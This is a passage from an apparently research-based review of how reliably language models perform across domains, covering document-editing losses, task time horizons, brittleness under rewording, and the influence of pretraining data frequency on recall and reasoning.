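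All these effects are small, so no single feature explains much about which documents survive. The features also overlap, and the comparison can't separate the effects of code's repetition and symbols from those of its advantages in training.

The type of edit also matters a little. GPT 5.2 scored lower on edits that involved splitting and merging files or sorting content into classes, and higher on edits that changed short pieces of text in place. The strongest of these correlations was only −0.08, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation in scores. The number of operations in an edit made a more visible difference, as average scores fell from 94% for one operation to 83% for five.

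On a single round trip, GPT 5.2 averaged 97% in science and engineering domains and 90% in everyday ones such as recipes. If it kept losing content at those rates, the seven-point gap would grow to about 42 points after ten round trips. The actual gap was probably smaller because GPT 5.2's losses slowed as the task got longer, but even half of that would matter far more to a user than the initial gap.

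Four models did worse when the researchers gave them a simple harness with commands to read, write and delete files and to run Python. Tools might have been expected to prevent much of the damage, because a short program can split a ledger without retyping any of it. With the harness, GPT 5.4's score after 20 interactions fell from 71.5% to 68.3%, GPT 5.2's from 66.1% to 63.4%, GPT 5.1's from 60.5% to 52.1% and GPT 4.1's from 49.5% to 40.4%.

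The result is more surprising because the harness also gave the models an advantage. Without tools, a model had to read all the irrelevant files, and removing those files raised GPT 5.4's final score by six points. With tools, it saw only their names unless it opened them, and it opened about one in six. But the models also had to read two to five times as many input tokens with tools, which may have offset that advantage.

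These results come from one basic harness. Microsoft describes the work as a deliberate stress test and warns that its harness does not represent commercial products built for particular kinds of work, which can add checking steps and specialised tools. For example, a ledger program that rejected any edit that changed the total would catch many of the errors the models left in place.

### Can scores from 52 different parsers be compared?

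A score of 80% in accounting and 80% in music may reflect different amounts of damage, because each domain has its own parser and its own rules for combining errors into a score. One parser might count a wrong amount as a completely wrong entry, while another gives partial credit for a note with the right pitch and the wrong length.

The researchers did impose one common rule. If someone removes K of a document's N parts, the score must be no higher than 1 − K/N, so a ledger that has lost 10 of its 100 entries can score at most 0.90. This stops a parser from being too lenient about missing content, but a parser can still be harsher than the others. The rule also doesn't cover how to grade content that is present but wrong, which is the main problem with the strongest models.

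The threshold for a severe failure has a similar weakness. In a recipe with eight steps, losing one step lowers the score by at least 12.5 points, which counts as severe. In a ledger with 200 entries, the model could lose 19 and stay below the threshold if the parser deducted points in exact proportion to the entries lost. Some domains may therefore appear to fail suddenly because their documents have few parts.

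There is also no general measure against which to calibrate the parsers. The researchers compared the parsers' scores with those from text-matching formulas and AI judges. On cases where the restored document had roughly the right length, the best alternative, GPT 5.4 as a judge, had a rank correlation of only 0.47 with the parsers. The researchers take this as a reason to use specialised parsers, and an AI judge can indeed miss a changed digit. But a low correlation can't show which measure is wrong, or whether different parsers give similar scores to equally serious errors.

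Comparisons within a domain avoid this problem, since the same parser scores every model at every length. Comparisons between domains are also fairly safe near 100%, because a perfect score in any domain means that the parser found no meaningful difference. The finding that models preserve Python and damage most other files is therefore more reliable than any ranking of domains with mid-range scores.

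A model can still score well after a poor edit, because the test checks only the restored document and an edit that half follows the first instruction may be easier to undo. An AI judge found that the models at least attempted the instruction in 94% of the steps it examined, but only partly carried it out in 17%.

Chance matters too, since each domain has only about six documents. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a severe failure in 38% of its runs, at a cost of about 50 points each. If that risk were the same everywhere, the standard error of its score in one domain would be roughly

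50 × √(0.38 × 0.62/6) ≈ 10 points.

A difference of ten points between two domains is thus weak evidence that Gemini is better at one of them. The extreme scores are harder to attribute to chance. If each document had a 38% risk of a severe failure regardless of domain, about three of the 52 domains would have no severe failures in their six documents, but Gemini reached 98% in 11.

The Python result is even stronger. Ten of the 19 models had a severe failure in more than three quarters of their runs. Since 17 of the 19 were lossless in Python, at least eight of those ten were too. Each of them would have had less than a one in 6,000 chance of avoiding a severe failure in all six Python documents by luck.

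### How long a task can models complete in each domain?

Time horizons let us compare domains without a common scoring scale. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, published in July 2025 by METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, compares nine benchmarks by how long their tasks take people. METR defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a person two hours, which the agent usually finishes much faster.

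To estimate the horizon, researchers fit a curve to a model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. Leaving out a correction for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions, the chance of success on a task of length t is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h/t))),

where h is the time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls with length. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half. On METR's own software and research tasks, β averages about 0.6, so each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by e^0.6, or about 1.8.

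In early 2025, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more on software, competition mathematics and science questions. Their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for computer use, in which an agent operates websites or desktop programs. The hundredfold gap was on OSWorld, a test of desktop work. Computer-use horizons were growing about as quickly as the others, though, and METR estimated that computer use was about two years behind.

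The table uses the formula to compare a horizon of 100 minutes with one of two minutes on tasks of various lengths, with β = 0.6 for both.

| Time the task takes a person | Success with a 100-minute horizon | Success with a 2-minute horizon | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | 99.7% | 93% | 7 |
| 15 minutes | 84% | 15% | 69 |
| 16 hours | 12% | 0.5% | 12 |

The gap widens and then closes again, as it does under p^N, but much more gradually.

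The computer-use figure is uncertain because METR had only overall scores for OSWorld and had to assume that β was 0.6 there too. Suppose an agent completes 30% of a set of two-minute tasks. Its horizon is 45 seconds if β is 0.6, but 17 seconds if β is 0.3 and 74 seconds if β is 1.2. An error of this size could turn a 100-fold gap into a gap of perhaps 60-fold or 250-fold, but it couldn't eliminate the gap.

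The cause of the gap is also unclear. OSWorld traced 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. An agent that knows which button to press but misses it has a problem with perception or control rather than reasoning about the domain. But agents also had short horizons on WebArena, where they could read a page's underlying structure instead of a picture of it, so inaccurate clicks can't be the whole explanation.

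In some domains, longer material doesn't make a task much harder. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly about videos under two minutes and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. METR suspects that the number of reasoning steps doesn't grow with the length of the video, since questions about longer videos are often no more complicated. For this reason, METR left video out of its main comparison.

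#### What has changed since 2025?

In January 2026, a METR researcher who had helped develop the measure wrote that horizons still differ between domains "by orders of magnitude". The note repeats the 40- to 100-fold gap from 2025 without remeasuring it. It also gives Claude 4.5 Sonnet a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world, and Claude Opus 4.5 one of 4 hours 49 minutes on software tasks. The ratio between these two figures is very rough, because the 95% confidence interval for the second runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

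The software horizon has kept growing. METR (2026) used a larger set of tasks and again found a long-run doubling time of 196 days. By May 2026 the best models were reaching the limit of what those tasks could measure, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. It still refers readers to the 2025 comparison for differences between domains.

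Computer use has probably improved a great deal as well. According to *Agents that can actually drive your computer*, on the tracking site gentic.news, Claude Opus 4.7 had reached 82.8% by mid-2026 on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the test on which human experts score 72.4%. Part of the improvement came from changes to the harness, which repaired its zoom tool and let the model write eight times as much per turn. This is a secondary source, and a score isn't a time horizon, so we can't use it to calculate a new ratio. But the result is a good reason not to treat the hundredfold gap as current.

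### When "longer" means different things

Human working time is a convenient but sometimes misleading measure of task length, because different parts of a job can be slow for people and agents. Khanal and colleagues found that a document-processing task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes might need only four to eight tool calls from an agent, while a software task that takes a person just as long needs 15 to 25. An agent that gets 95% of calls right in both domains would complete 74% of document tasks that need six calls, but only 36% of software tasks that need 20.

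This helps explain why performance in their tests declined most steeply in software and hardly at all in document processing. The table gives the average score, with partial credit, for their ten open models.

| Domain | Under 5 minutes | 5–30 minutes | 30–120 minutes | Over 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
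| Document processing | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

The gap between the best and worst domain was 0.16 on the shortest tasks, narrowed to 0.09 on tasks of 30 to 120 minutes, and widened to 0.27 on the longest. The order of the domains also reversed, with software going from the easiest on the shortest tasks to the hardest on the longest. A developer who chose where to use an agent from its performance on five-minute tasks would have picked software, where it did worst on long tasks.

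However, the averages combine two very different groups of models. On tasks over 30 minutes, five of the ten models completed between 70% and 82% of the software tasks, while the other five completed between 0.5% and 21%. Much of the drop in software therefore comes from the weaker half. Kimi K2.5 was nearly even across the three domains, at 82% in software, 79% in web research and 84% in document processing. GLM-4.5 Air did well in software (77%) and documents (91%) but completed only 50% in web research. Llama 3.3 70B, by contrast, completed 68% in web research and 12% in software.

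Khanal and colleagues also argue that reliability falls faster than p^N predicts, because an agent that makes one mistake tends to persist in it. Qwen3 30B completed 76% of tasks of under five minutes, from which they calculate that it should complete 33% of the 30- to 120-minute tasks. It completed 22%. But the 33% figure depends on the longer tasks having only about four times as many steps. If they have more, p^N would predict a lower figure and the shortfall could disappear. Even if the ratio is four, DeepSeek V3 did better than predicted, completing 85% against an expected 74%.

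The harness may have added to the decline in the software domain, because it stopped an attempt once the model had read 120,000 input tokens. Agents would tend to reach that limit sooner in domains that need more tool calls.

Counting an agent's steps would avoid the problem with human time. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, define a task's length as the smallest number of actions that would complete it. For example, buying a pair of wireless headphones online for less than $200 has a length of eight, even if an agent takes more actions. Their benchmark, HORIZON, starts with short tasks in four domains (websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots) and extends them level by level.

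Two models from 2025, GPT-5-mini and Claude-4-Sonnet, attempted tasks in all four domains. In each, their success rates fell abruptly rather than steadily as tasks got longer. The rates collapsed after very few extensions on websites and dropped steeply from the start with robots, but stayed moderate until later levels in operating systems and databases. In every domain except robotics, the two models' scores also converged near the bottom once the tasks became too hard.

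One level adds more steps in some domains than in others, so the results don't show that models are least stable on websites. In operating systems, an extension typically inserts one or two permission checks into an existing task, and in databases it may add two or three filtering operations. For websites and robots, where performance collapsed earliest, it adds a whole new task. Three website tasks of eight actions each require at least 24 actions, while two extensions in an operating system might add only two to four.

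At least one of these domains would look different if task length were measured in steps. Wang and colleagues note that agents controlling robots can break down after only a few consecutive actions, while web agents can remain reliable over a similar number. Robot control therefore looks fragile by either measure, but much of the apparent weakness on websites may come from how many steps each extension adds.

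## Are answers easier to upset by rewording in some domains?

Rewording changes some of a model's answers in every field discussed here, from building maintenance to medicine. It is less clear that rewording has a larger effect in some domains than in others, because the most detailed studies each cover a single field. In studies that compare several domains, the differences are hard to separate from the effects of question difficulty and small question sets.

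### How researchers measure brittleness

Brittleness is a large loss of accuracy after a change that should not matter. To measure it, researchers take a question with a known answer, change its wording, its order or some irrelevant detail, and count how often the model still gets it right. This tests stability under rewording, which is distinct from stability under repetition or over length. Renaming every object in a planning problem also leaves the solution intact, but it tests the model's familiarity with the problem more than its sensitivity to wording.

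Other changes to a question should change the answer. *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026), a test of industrial maintenance, includes a question about a chiller that is switched off but has drawn more than 5 kilowatts for three hours. The right explanation is that an oil heater may be running. Rewording "run status = 0" as "the chiller is off" should not affect the answer. But changing "more than 5 kilowatts" to "less than 5 kilowatts" describes a different situation, and a model that gives the same answer may have ignored the number. A model that always ignored the number would still seem robust to rewording, so both kinds of test are needed.

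*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) counts a change as meaning-preserving if it leaves the correct answer the same and removes nothing needed to reach it. An AI judge checked samples of every type of change, and three experts checked the riskiest types, such as typos and deleted words. Overall, 99.8% of the cases checked kept all the crucial information.

Their method separates brittleness from difficulty. Score each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and put every question to the model in several wordings. The variance of the scores then splits into two parts:

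total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question.

The first part comes from some questions being harder than others, and the second from the same question being answered correctly in one wording and wrongly in another. Brittleness is the second part divided by the total. Suppose a model scores 50% in two domains. In one, it gets half the questions right in every wording and the other half wrong in every wording, so its brittleness is 0. In the other, it gets every question right in half of the wordings, so its brittleness is 1.

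A model can have a high brittleness score even if few of its answers change. If a model is given 100 questions in ten wordings each, gets 80 right every time and fails each of the other 20 in just one wording, its accuracy is 98% and its brittleness is 0.92. The brittleness score is high because nearly all of the model's few errors depend on wording. Brittleness scores for two domains therefore mean little without the accuracy in each. Romanou and colleagues also ran each model only once per wording, so some of what they count as brittleness may be random variation.

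How many points a model loses depends heavily on the type of rewording. The table shows the losses for four models on six multiple-choice tests of general knowledge, science, mathematics and logic. Each figure is the loss from the most damaging change of that type, averaged over the six tests.

| Model | Typos and spacing | Extra characters around the prompt | Added context, such as a persona | Paraphrase |
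|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Most models did worse with typos than with a complete paraphrase. Romanou and colleagues suggest that models may be more robust to paraphrasing, or that GPT-4o may have made the questions easier by paraphrasing them into standard language. Either way, a domain tested with typos would look less stable than one tested with paraphrases, even if a model were equally stable in both.

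### Maintenance rules for 16 types of equipment

DiagnosticIQ allows a comparison of narrow domains within one industry. De Silva and colleagues created its 6,690 multiple-choice questions about 16 types of equipment from 118 rules that link sensor readings to likely faults and repairs. Engineers developed the rules over seven years. Nine engineering practitioners averaged 45% on a sample of 40 questions. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest on the full test, with 73.6% averaged over the equipment types. It scored 59.8% on Pro, a harder version with ten options per question instead of four.

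In the standard version, Opus scored above 85% on boilers, backup power supplies and two types of heat exchanger. In Pro, its score on boilers fell by only six points, to at least 79%, but its scores fell by 27 points on pumps and about 25 on cooling towers, leaving both below 35%. De Silva and colleagues note that the largest losses came on equipment whose rules involve several connected systems. A cooling tower's behaviour, for example, depends on the chiller and the weather.

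Extra options leave the correct answer unchanged, but they also make a question harder, so these losses aren't a pure measure of brittleness. The number of rules is a bigger problem. A model tends to get most of the questions from one rule right or most of them wrong, and De Silva and colleagues calculate that 5,180 of their questions carry only as much information as about 130 independent ones. Boilers have six rules, pumps five, cooling towers four and backup power supplies one. Models' accuracy typically varies from rule to rule with a standard deviation of about 22 points, which gives the gap between boilers and pumps a standard error of roughly

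22 × √(1/6 + 1/5) ≈ 13 points.

A gap of 44 points is about 3.3 standard errors. Sixteen types of equipment can be compared in 120 pairs, so with a Bonferroni correction a gap must reach about 3.5 standard errors to be significant. The difference may well be real, but a few unusually hard pump rules could also have produced it.

#### What happened when the questions changed form

In another variant, De Silva and colleagues shuffled the conditions and options in the Pro questions, relabelled the options and replaced the sentence that asks the question. None of the ten models was right in both the original and the changed form on more than 51.5% of questions. The rest include many questions that the models had failed in their original form, so the last column below divides the share right in both forms by the share right originally.

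| Model | Right originally | Right after the change | Right both times | Right answers that survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.7% | 58.4% | 51.5% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 59.9% | 48.0% | 82% |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.5% | 52.5% | 44.9% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48.1% | 45.1% | 36.7% | 76% |

Opus's overall accuracy rose by about a point, although 11% of its answers went from right to wrong and 12% went from wrong to right. It would get a perfect score on a measure that only compares average accuracy before and after the change, like the robustness ratio of Rabanser and colleagues. The published figures may contain some errors, since they show two Mistral models being right both times more often than they were right after the change, which is impossible.

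Rewriting the symbolic conditions as ordinary prose had a smaller effect, lowering accuracy by an average of 4.2 points across 17 models. Opus lost two points and Llama 3.3 70B lost almost ten. De Silva and colleagues don't break these results down by type of equipment, so the results don't show whether answers about pumps are easier to upset than answers about boilers.

#### What happened when the rules were inverted

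De Silva and colleagues also reversed the comparisons in the rules, turning "more than" into "less than", and added the option "None of the above", which they treated as the only correct answer. Claude Opus 4.6 kept its old answer on 63% of these questions and chose the new option on 21%. Five of the eight models tested kept the old answer at least 48% of the time, and no model chose the new option on more than 24%. De Silva and colleagues conclude that models treat the rules more as templates to recognise than as conditions to evaluate.

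The old answer may sometimes still be right, though. If the chiller is off and drawing *less* than 5 kilowatts, an oil heater is still a reasonable explanation. De Silva and colleagues checked the inverted questions by hand but report no human scores on them, so it is unclear how often an engineer would also have kept the old answer. The four leading models lost only about two points when the researchers replaced words that linked the conditions to just one of the options, so simple word-matching doesn't explain their success on the original questions.

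### Are some kinds of facts more stable?

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) compared three domains directly in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, though they varied the context of a statement, not its wording. They tested 12 open models from 2024 and early 2025 on statements about city locations, medical uses of drugs and word definitions. A probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activity, estimated how likely the model was to treat each statement as true, false or neither. They defined the model's beliefs as the statements classified as true, and set a threshold, t, at the lowest probability of "true" among those beliefs.

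They then put each belief P after every other statement x that the model didn't reject, in the form "Given x, P", and estimated the probability again. The graded stability of P is

γ(P) = (number of statements x after which the probability of P stays above t) / (number of statements x tested).

If "The city of Surat is located in India" stayed above the threshold after 880 of 1,000 other statements, its stability would be 0.88. Dies and colleagues averaged the stability scores of each model's beliefs in each domain, then took the median across the 12 models. The median was 0.88 for city locations, 0.74 for word definitions and 0.71 for medical uses. City locations were the most stable domain for 11 of the 12 models.

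They suggest this is because a city's location is a clear-cut fact, whereas drug uses require specialised knowledge and word meanings are often ambiguous. This explanation fits the order of the scores, but familiarity could also explain it, since ordinary text probably mentions the locations of cities more often than the approved uses of drugs. Distinguishing between the two explanations would require testing facts that are clear-cut but rarely mentioned, or ambiguous but often mentioned.

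The size of the gap is also uncertain. A second way of estimating the probabilities moved most scores towards 1, and Dies and colleagues warn that the differences partly reflect which statements each set contains. Stability was somewhat related to behaviour. When the researchers matched beliefs of similar probability and challenged the model about them three times, its confidence changed more on the less stable beliefs in 30 of 36 combinations of model and domain, though the effect was clearly distinguishable from zero in only 11 of those.

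### Does medical training make medical answers steadier?

*Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues, 2026) found no general advantage for models with extra medical training when medical questions were reworded. Such training should help if unfamiliar vocabulary makes answers less stable. The study compared seven general models with nine medical ones on 200 questions from two sets, MedQA and DiagnosisQA. All the models were open and fairly small (1.5 to 8 billion parameters).

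GPT-4o-mini wrote ten versions of each question, for example by expanding abbreviations or replacing clinical terms with everyday ones. Similarity scores are a poor check on these versions, because "has chest pain" and "denies chest pain" score as similar despite having opposite meanings. The researchers instead used three models trained to judge whether one text logically implies another. They kept a version only if at least two of the models classified it and the original as implying each other. Two AI judges and a clinician then reviewed the remaining versions, which left 1,761.

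Depending on the model and the question set, 7% to 17% of rewordings changed the answer. Each question had about nine rewordings, so a larger share of questions, 15% to 37%, had at least one that turned a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right. Recasting the question and switching to everyday language disrupted answers the most, while changing abbreviations or grammatical voice usually had less effect.

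A more accurate model can be less stable under rewording. On MedQA, the biomedical version of Qwen3 8B scored 72%, compared with 56% for the general version, but rewording changed whether its answer was correct on 37% of questions, compared with 32%. On DiagnosisQA, the biomedical version was more stable, with rewording affecting 18% of questions compared with 28%. Most comparisons between matched general and medical models showed no statistically significant difference, but with only 100 questions in each set, a modest benefit could have gone undetected.

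Other results complicate comparisons between domains. Both question sets are medical, but most models were less stable on MedQA, the harder one. The lowest rate on MedQA, 15%, was from the general model Qwen2.5 1.5B, which got only 29% of the questions right and so had few right answers to lose. The main test also ran the models in compressed form, which raised the rate by up to eight points, as much as many of the differences between models.

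### Are more accurate models more robust?

Larger and newer models have the same problem. Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning*, turned 620 problems in biology, chemistry, physics and mathematics into tasks of 3 to 13 dependent turns, then ran eight recent models on each task with and without a disturbance. One type of disturbance was a false premise, such as the claim that a catalyst changes a reaction's equilibrium constant. The right answer stayed the same, so a careful agent should have rejected the premise.

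| Model | Undisturbed accuracy | Accuracy with a false premise | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 96.4% | 65.4% | 31.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.8% | 73.5% | 21.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.1% | 72.2% | 16.9 |

GPT-5.6 was the most accurate of the three on undisturbed tasks and the least accurate once they contained a false premise. It lost 32% of its original accuracy, while Claude Opus 5 lost 19%, so its higher starting point doesn't explain this. Claude Opus 5 was also the AI grader, which could have favoured its own answers, but an answer counted as correct only if human graders agreed.

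Most of the 13 disturbances in the study, including false premises, change the content of a problem. Two are closer to rewording, and they did much less harm. Replacing scientific terms with equivalents ("vitamin C" for "ascorbic acid") lowered the models' scores by 3.4 points on average near the start of a task and 9.6 near the end. Changing the units lowered them by 3.7 and 10.9 points. Lyu and colleagues suggest that an agent has fewer chances to notice and correct a late mistake. A test that rewords only the opening question could therefore underestimate brittleness in domains with long tasks.

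### Easy questions and familiar questions

Models don't necessarily give stable answers to questions that people find easy. In Humanity's First Exam, the five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently.

In DiagnosticIQ, by contrast, none of the nine practitioners correctly answered any of a group of 12 questions, out of 40 sampled, but the best model got 10 of the 12 right. De Silva and colleagues found that the ones most models solved tended to have answers that shared technical vocabulary with the conditions, while those with vaguer answers, such as "Larger AHU problem" (an AHU is an air handling unit), stayed hard. How difficult people find a question is therefore a poor guide to how reliably a model will answer it. The model's familiarity with the material might be a better guide, but neither test measures how often similar questions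 appeared in the models' training data.

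## Do models do better where their pretraining data is richer?

Models recall facts much more reliably when their pretraining data mentions those facts often. Their reasoning also depends on coverage, but it seems to depend on how often the data demonstrates a method rather than how often it contains the answer. Most of the evidence comes from short questions about numbers, names and ciphers, so it offers only a tentative explanation of why a model handles Python better than textile patterns.

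### What a fair test needs

To test whether more pretraining data on a domain makes a model more reliable there, researchers need a searchable training corpus, a count of how often the domain's terms or procedures appear in it, and a measure of accuracy that controls for difficulty. If they don't control for difficulty, a link between frequency and accuracy is only weak evidence that the data made the model more reliable. For example, a model might do better on common diseases than on rare ones because it has read more about them, or because rare diseases are harder to diagnose.

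Few pretraining corpora can be searched, because many developers publish a model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) but keep its data secret. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a family of reasoning models released with their training data, and names Marin and Apertus as other fully open releases. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) found that, across 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products, the number of mentions in an open corpus correlated strongly with Wikipedia page views. Page views might therefore partly substitute for counting how often a secret corpus mentions a name, but they would not show how often it contains examples of a task, such as reconciling a ledger.

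Procedures are harder to count than names because people describe them in many ways. *Generalization v.s. Memorization* (2024) partly addresses this problem. It takes pairs of phrases from examples of a task and counts how often each pair occurs together in the pretraining corpus.

### Arithmetic and ciphers

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) ran an early test using simple arithmetic in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*. They studied GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model whose developers had published its training text. They counted how often each number appeared in that text, then had GPT-J multiply numbers below 100 by numbers from 1 to 50. They defined the performance gap as the model's accuracy on problems whose first number was in the most frequent tenth, minus its accuracy on problems whose first number was in the least frequent tenth.

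With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 36% of the multiplications right overall, but the gap was 78 points. The gap stayed above 70 points with 4, 8 or 16 examples. Where GPT-J was right 88% of the time, the gap was 17 points.

Some of this gap probably reflects difficulty, because common numbers tend to be small or round and are easier to multiply by. Comparing 24 with 23 is fairer because they are almost the same size, yet GPT-J was still more than 20 points more accurate on 24, the more common number. Even the rare numbers appeared millions of times in the pretraining data. When the task was to convert decades into years, which only requires putting a zero on the end, the gap almost disappeared. Frequency may therefore matter less once a model has learned a procedure that works for every number.

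McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, controlled better for task difficulty. They reasoned that a system trained to predict internet text should do better when the task is common, when the correct answer is a likely piece of text and, to a lesser extent, when the input is likely. They expected this to hold even for tasks with a fixed rule and one right answer. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, including shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet.

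A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is over 100 times more common in internet text than a shift of 12, though the rule is the same. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" when it was encoded with a shift of 13. When the same sentence was encoded with a shift of 12, GPT-4 answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

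A shift of 13 has a built-in advantage. The alphabet has 26 letters, so shifting 13 places forwards or backwards gives the same result, and a model that confuses the two directions still gets the right answer. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) summarises a later result by Prabhakar and colleagues, in which GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B did well at shifts of 1, 3 and 13, all of which people commonly use, and worse at others. The symmetry can't explain this result, because a shift of 3, known as the Caesar cipher, doesn't have it.

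The test of likely and unlikely answers avoids the problem by keeping the cipher fixed and changing only the hidden message. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages made of likely word sequences and 13% of those made of unlikely ones. When it reversed lists of words, it scored 97% when the answer was a likely sequence and 53% when it was an unlikely one. A model with this tendency would be less reliable in domains where correct answers often look odd. It might replace an unusual but intended note in a musical score with a more conventional one.

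#### Does the effect persist in newer models?

The effect was weaker in o1-preview, a 2024 OpenAI model trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), o1-preview's accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. It did about equally well on common and rare versions of the original tasks, but some of these tasks had become too easy to show a difference. When McCoy and colleagues made sorting harder by using only words that began with "i", o1-preview did better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order.

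Unfamiliar tasks can also require more reasoning without lowering accuracy. The model formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%, but wrote far more reasoning when using the second letters. In a long job with a limit on turns or text, that extra reasoning could cause failures.

By autumn 2026, models could break much harder ciphers. The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026) reports that Carter Church used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to solve a Napoleonic code from 1809 in six hours. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher*, reports that Claude Fable 5.1 solved a 370-year-old cipher in 44 minutes, although a reader's comment links to a document that disputes the solution.

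The training data can hardly have contained the solution to a message nobody had ever decoded, so these successes count against the idea that models can only repeat answers they have seen. But codebreaking methods are well documented, and a wrong key usually produces nonsense, so a model can test its own guesses. Schneier credits this kind of searching and testing for the result. Stories of solved ciphers also don't include failure rates for common and rare ciphers, so they can't show whether the difference that McCoy and colleagues found has disappeared.

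### Which documents help a model reason?

Counting words can't show which documents a model learned a skill from. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, investigated this with influence functions. An influence score estimates how much the log-probability of an answer (the logarithm of the probability the model gives it) would change if one document had counted for more in training. To measure this exactly, they would have had to retrain the model for every document. They used an approximation instead:

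influence = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L

Here ∇L describes how the model's error on the document changes with its parameters, which determines the direction in which learning from the document moves them. ∇f describes how the log-probability of the answer changes with the parameters. H measures the curvature of the total training error, which determines how far the parameters can move in each direction before the model gets worse at everything else. A positive score means that learning from the document made the answer more likely.

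Ruis and colleagues scored 5 million pretraining documents for two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 mathematical ones, such as the slope of a line between two points.

Answers to the factual questions appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger, which was given more obscure questions. Answers to the mathematical questions appeared there only twice with the smaller model and never with the larger. For 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found answers to individual steps in lower-ranked documents, so a lack of answers in the documents doesn't fully explain the difference.

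The influential documents often showed how to solve the type of problem being asked. Documents that explained how to calculate a slope in code or formulas ranked among the 100 most influential for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others, whereas the models mostly drew on unrelated documents for different facts. An explanation of slopes can help with any pair of points, but a page about Mount Everest won't help with the height of another mountain. Based on these results, the study suggests that coverage of procedures matters more than coverage of answers.

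The benefit seems to be limited to similar problems, though. Influence scores were mostly uncorrelated between different kinds of mathematical question. If that is also true across professional domains, plenty of algebra in the training data may do little to help a model edit a textile pattern.

The study covered only a sample of the pretraining data, which may have missed the documents that most influence reasoning. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely because the documents that ranked highly were clearly relevant. They also ignored later training and chose kinds of maths problem that the models already solved at least 80% of the time. Their results therefore explain where a reliable skill comes from better than why a model is unreliable elsewhere.

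### What newer studies of open data have found

Simple recall is very strongly linked to how often a fact appears in the pretraining data. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found a correlation of 0.93 between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the chance that an open OLMo model would recall it after training on about 1.7 trillion tokens.

In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how exposure affected factual knowledge and reasoning in OLMo 2, an earlier fully open family. For facts, they wrote multiple-choice questions about people, places and concepts that appear very often in the corpus and others that appear only once. For reasoning, they used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. OLMo 2 had trained on one part of the set but not the other.

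| Model size (parameters) | Facts: frequent names | Facts: names seen once | Gap | Maths: problems seen | Maths: problems not seen | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 86.5% | 53.6% | 33 points | 80.2% | 74.3% | 6 points |
| 13 billion | 87.7% | 60.9% | 27 points | 85.7% | 81.0% | 5 points |
| 32 billion | 92.2% | 68.2% | 24 points | 90.1% | 87.6% | 2 points |

The models also answered more consistently for frequent names. When Ye and colleagues asked the same question repeatedly, the largest model gave its most common answer 97% of the time for frequent names but 82% of the time for names seen once. For the smallest model, the figures were 93% and 74%.

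The small gaps in mathematics fit the results of Ruis and colleagues. The unseen problems required the same kinds of calculation as those in the training data. A problem's difficulty mattered more than whether the model had seen it. The largest model scored 72% on a different set of mathematics problems that it had seen, well below its score on the unseen GSM8K problems. The test doesn't show what would happen if the method itself were rare in the training data.

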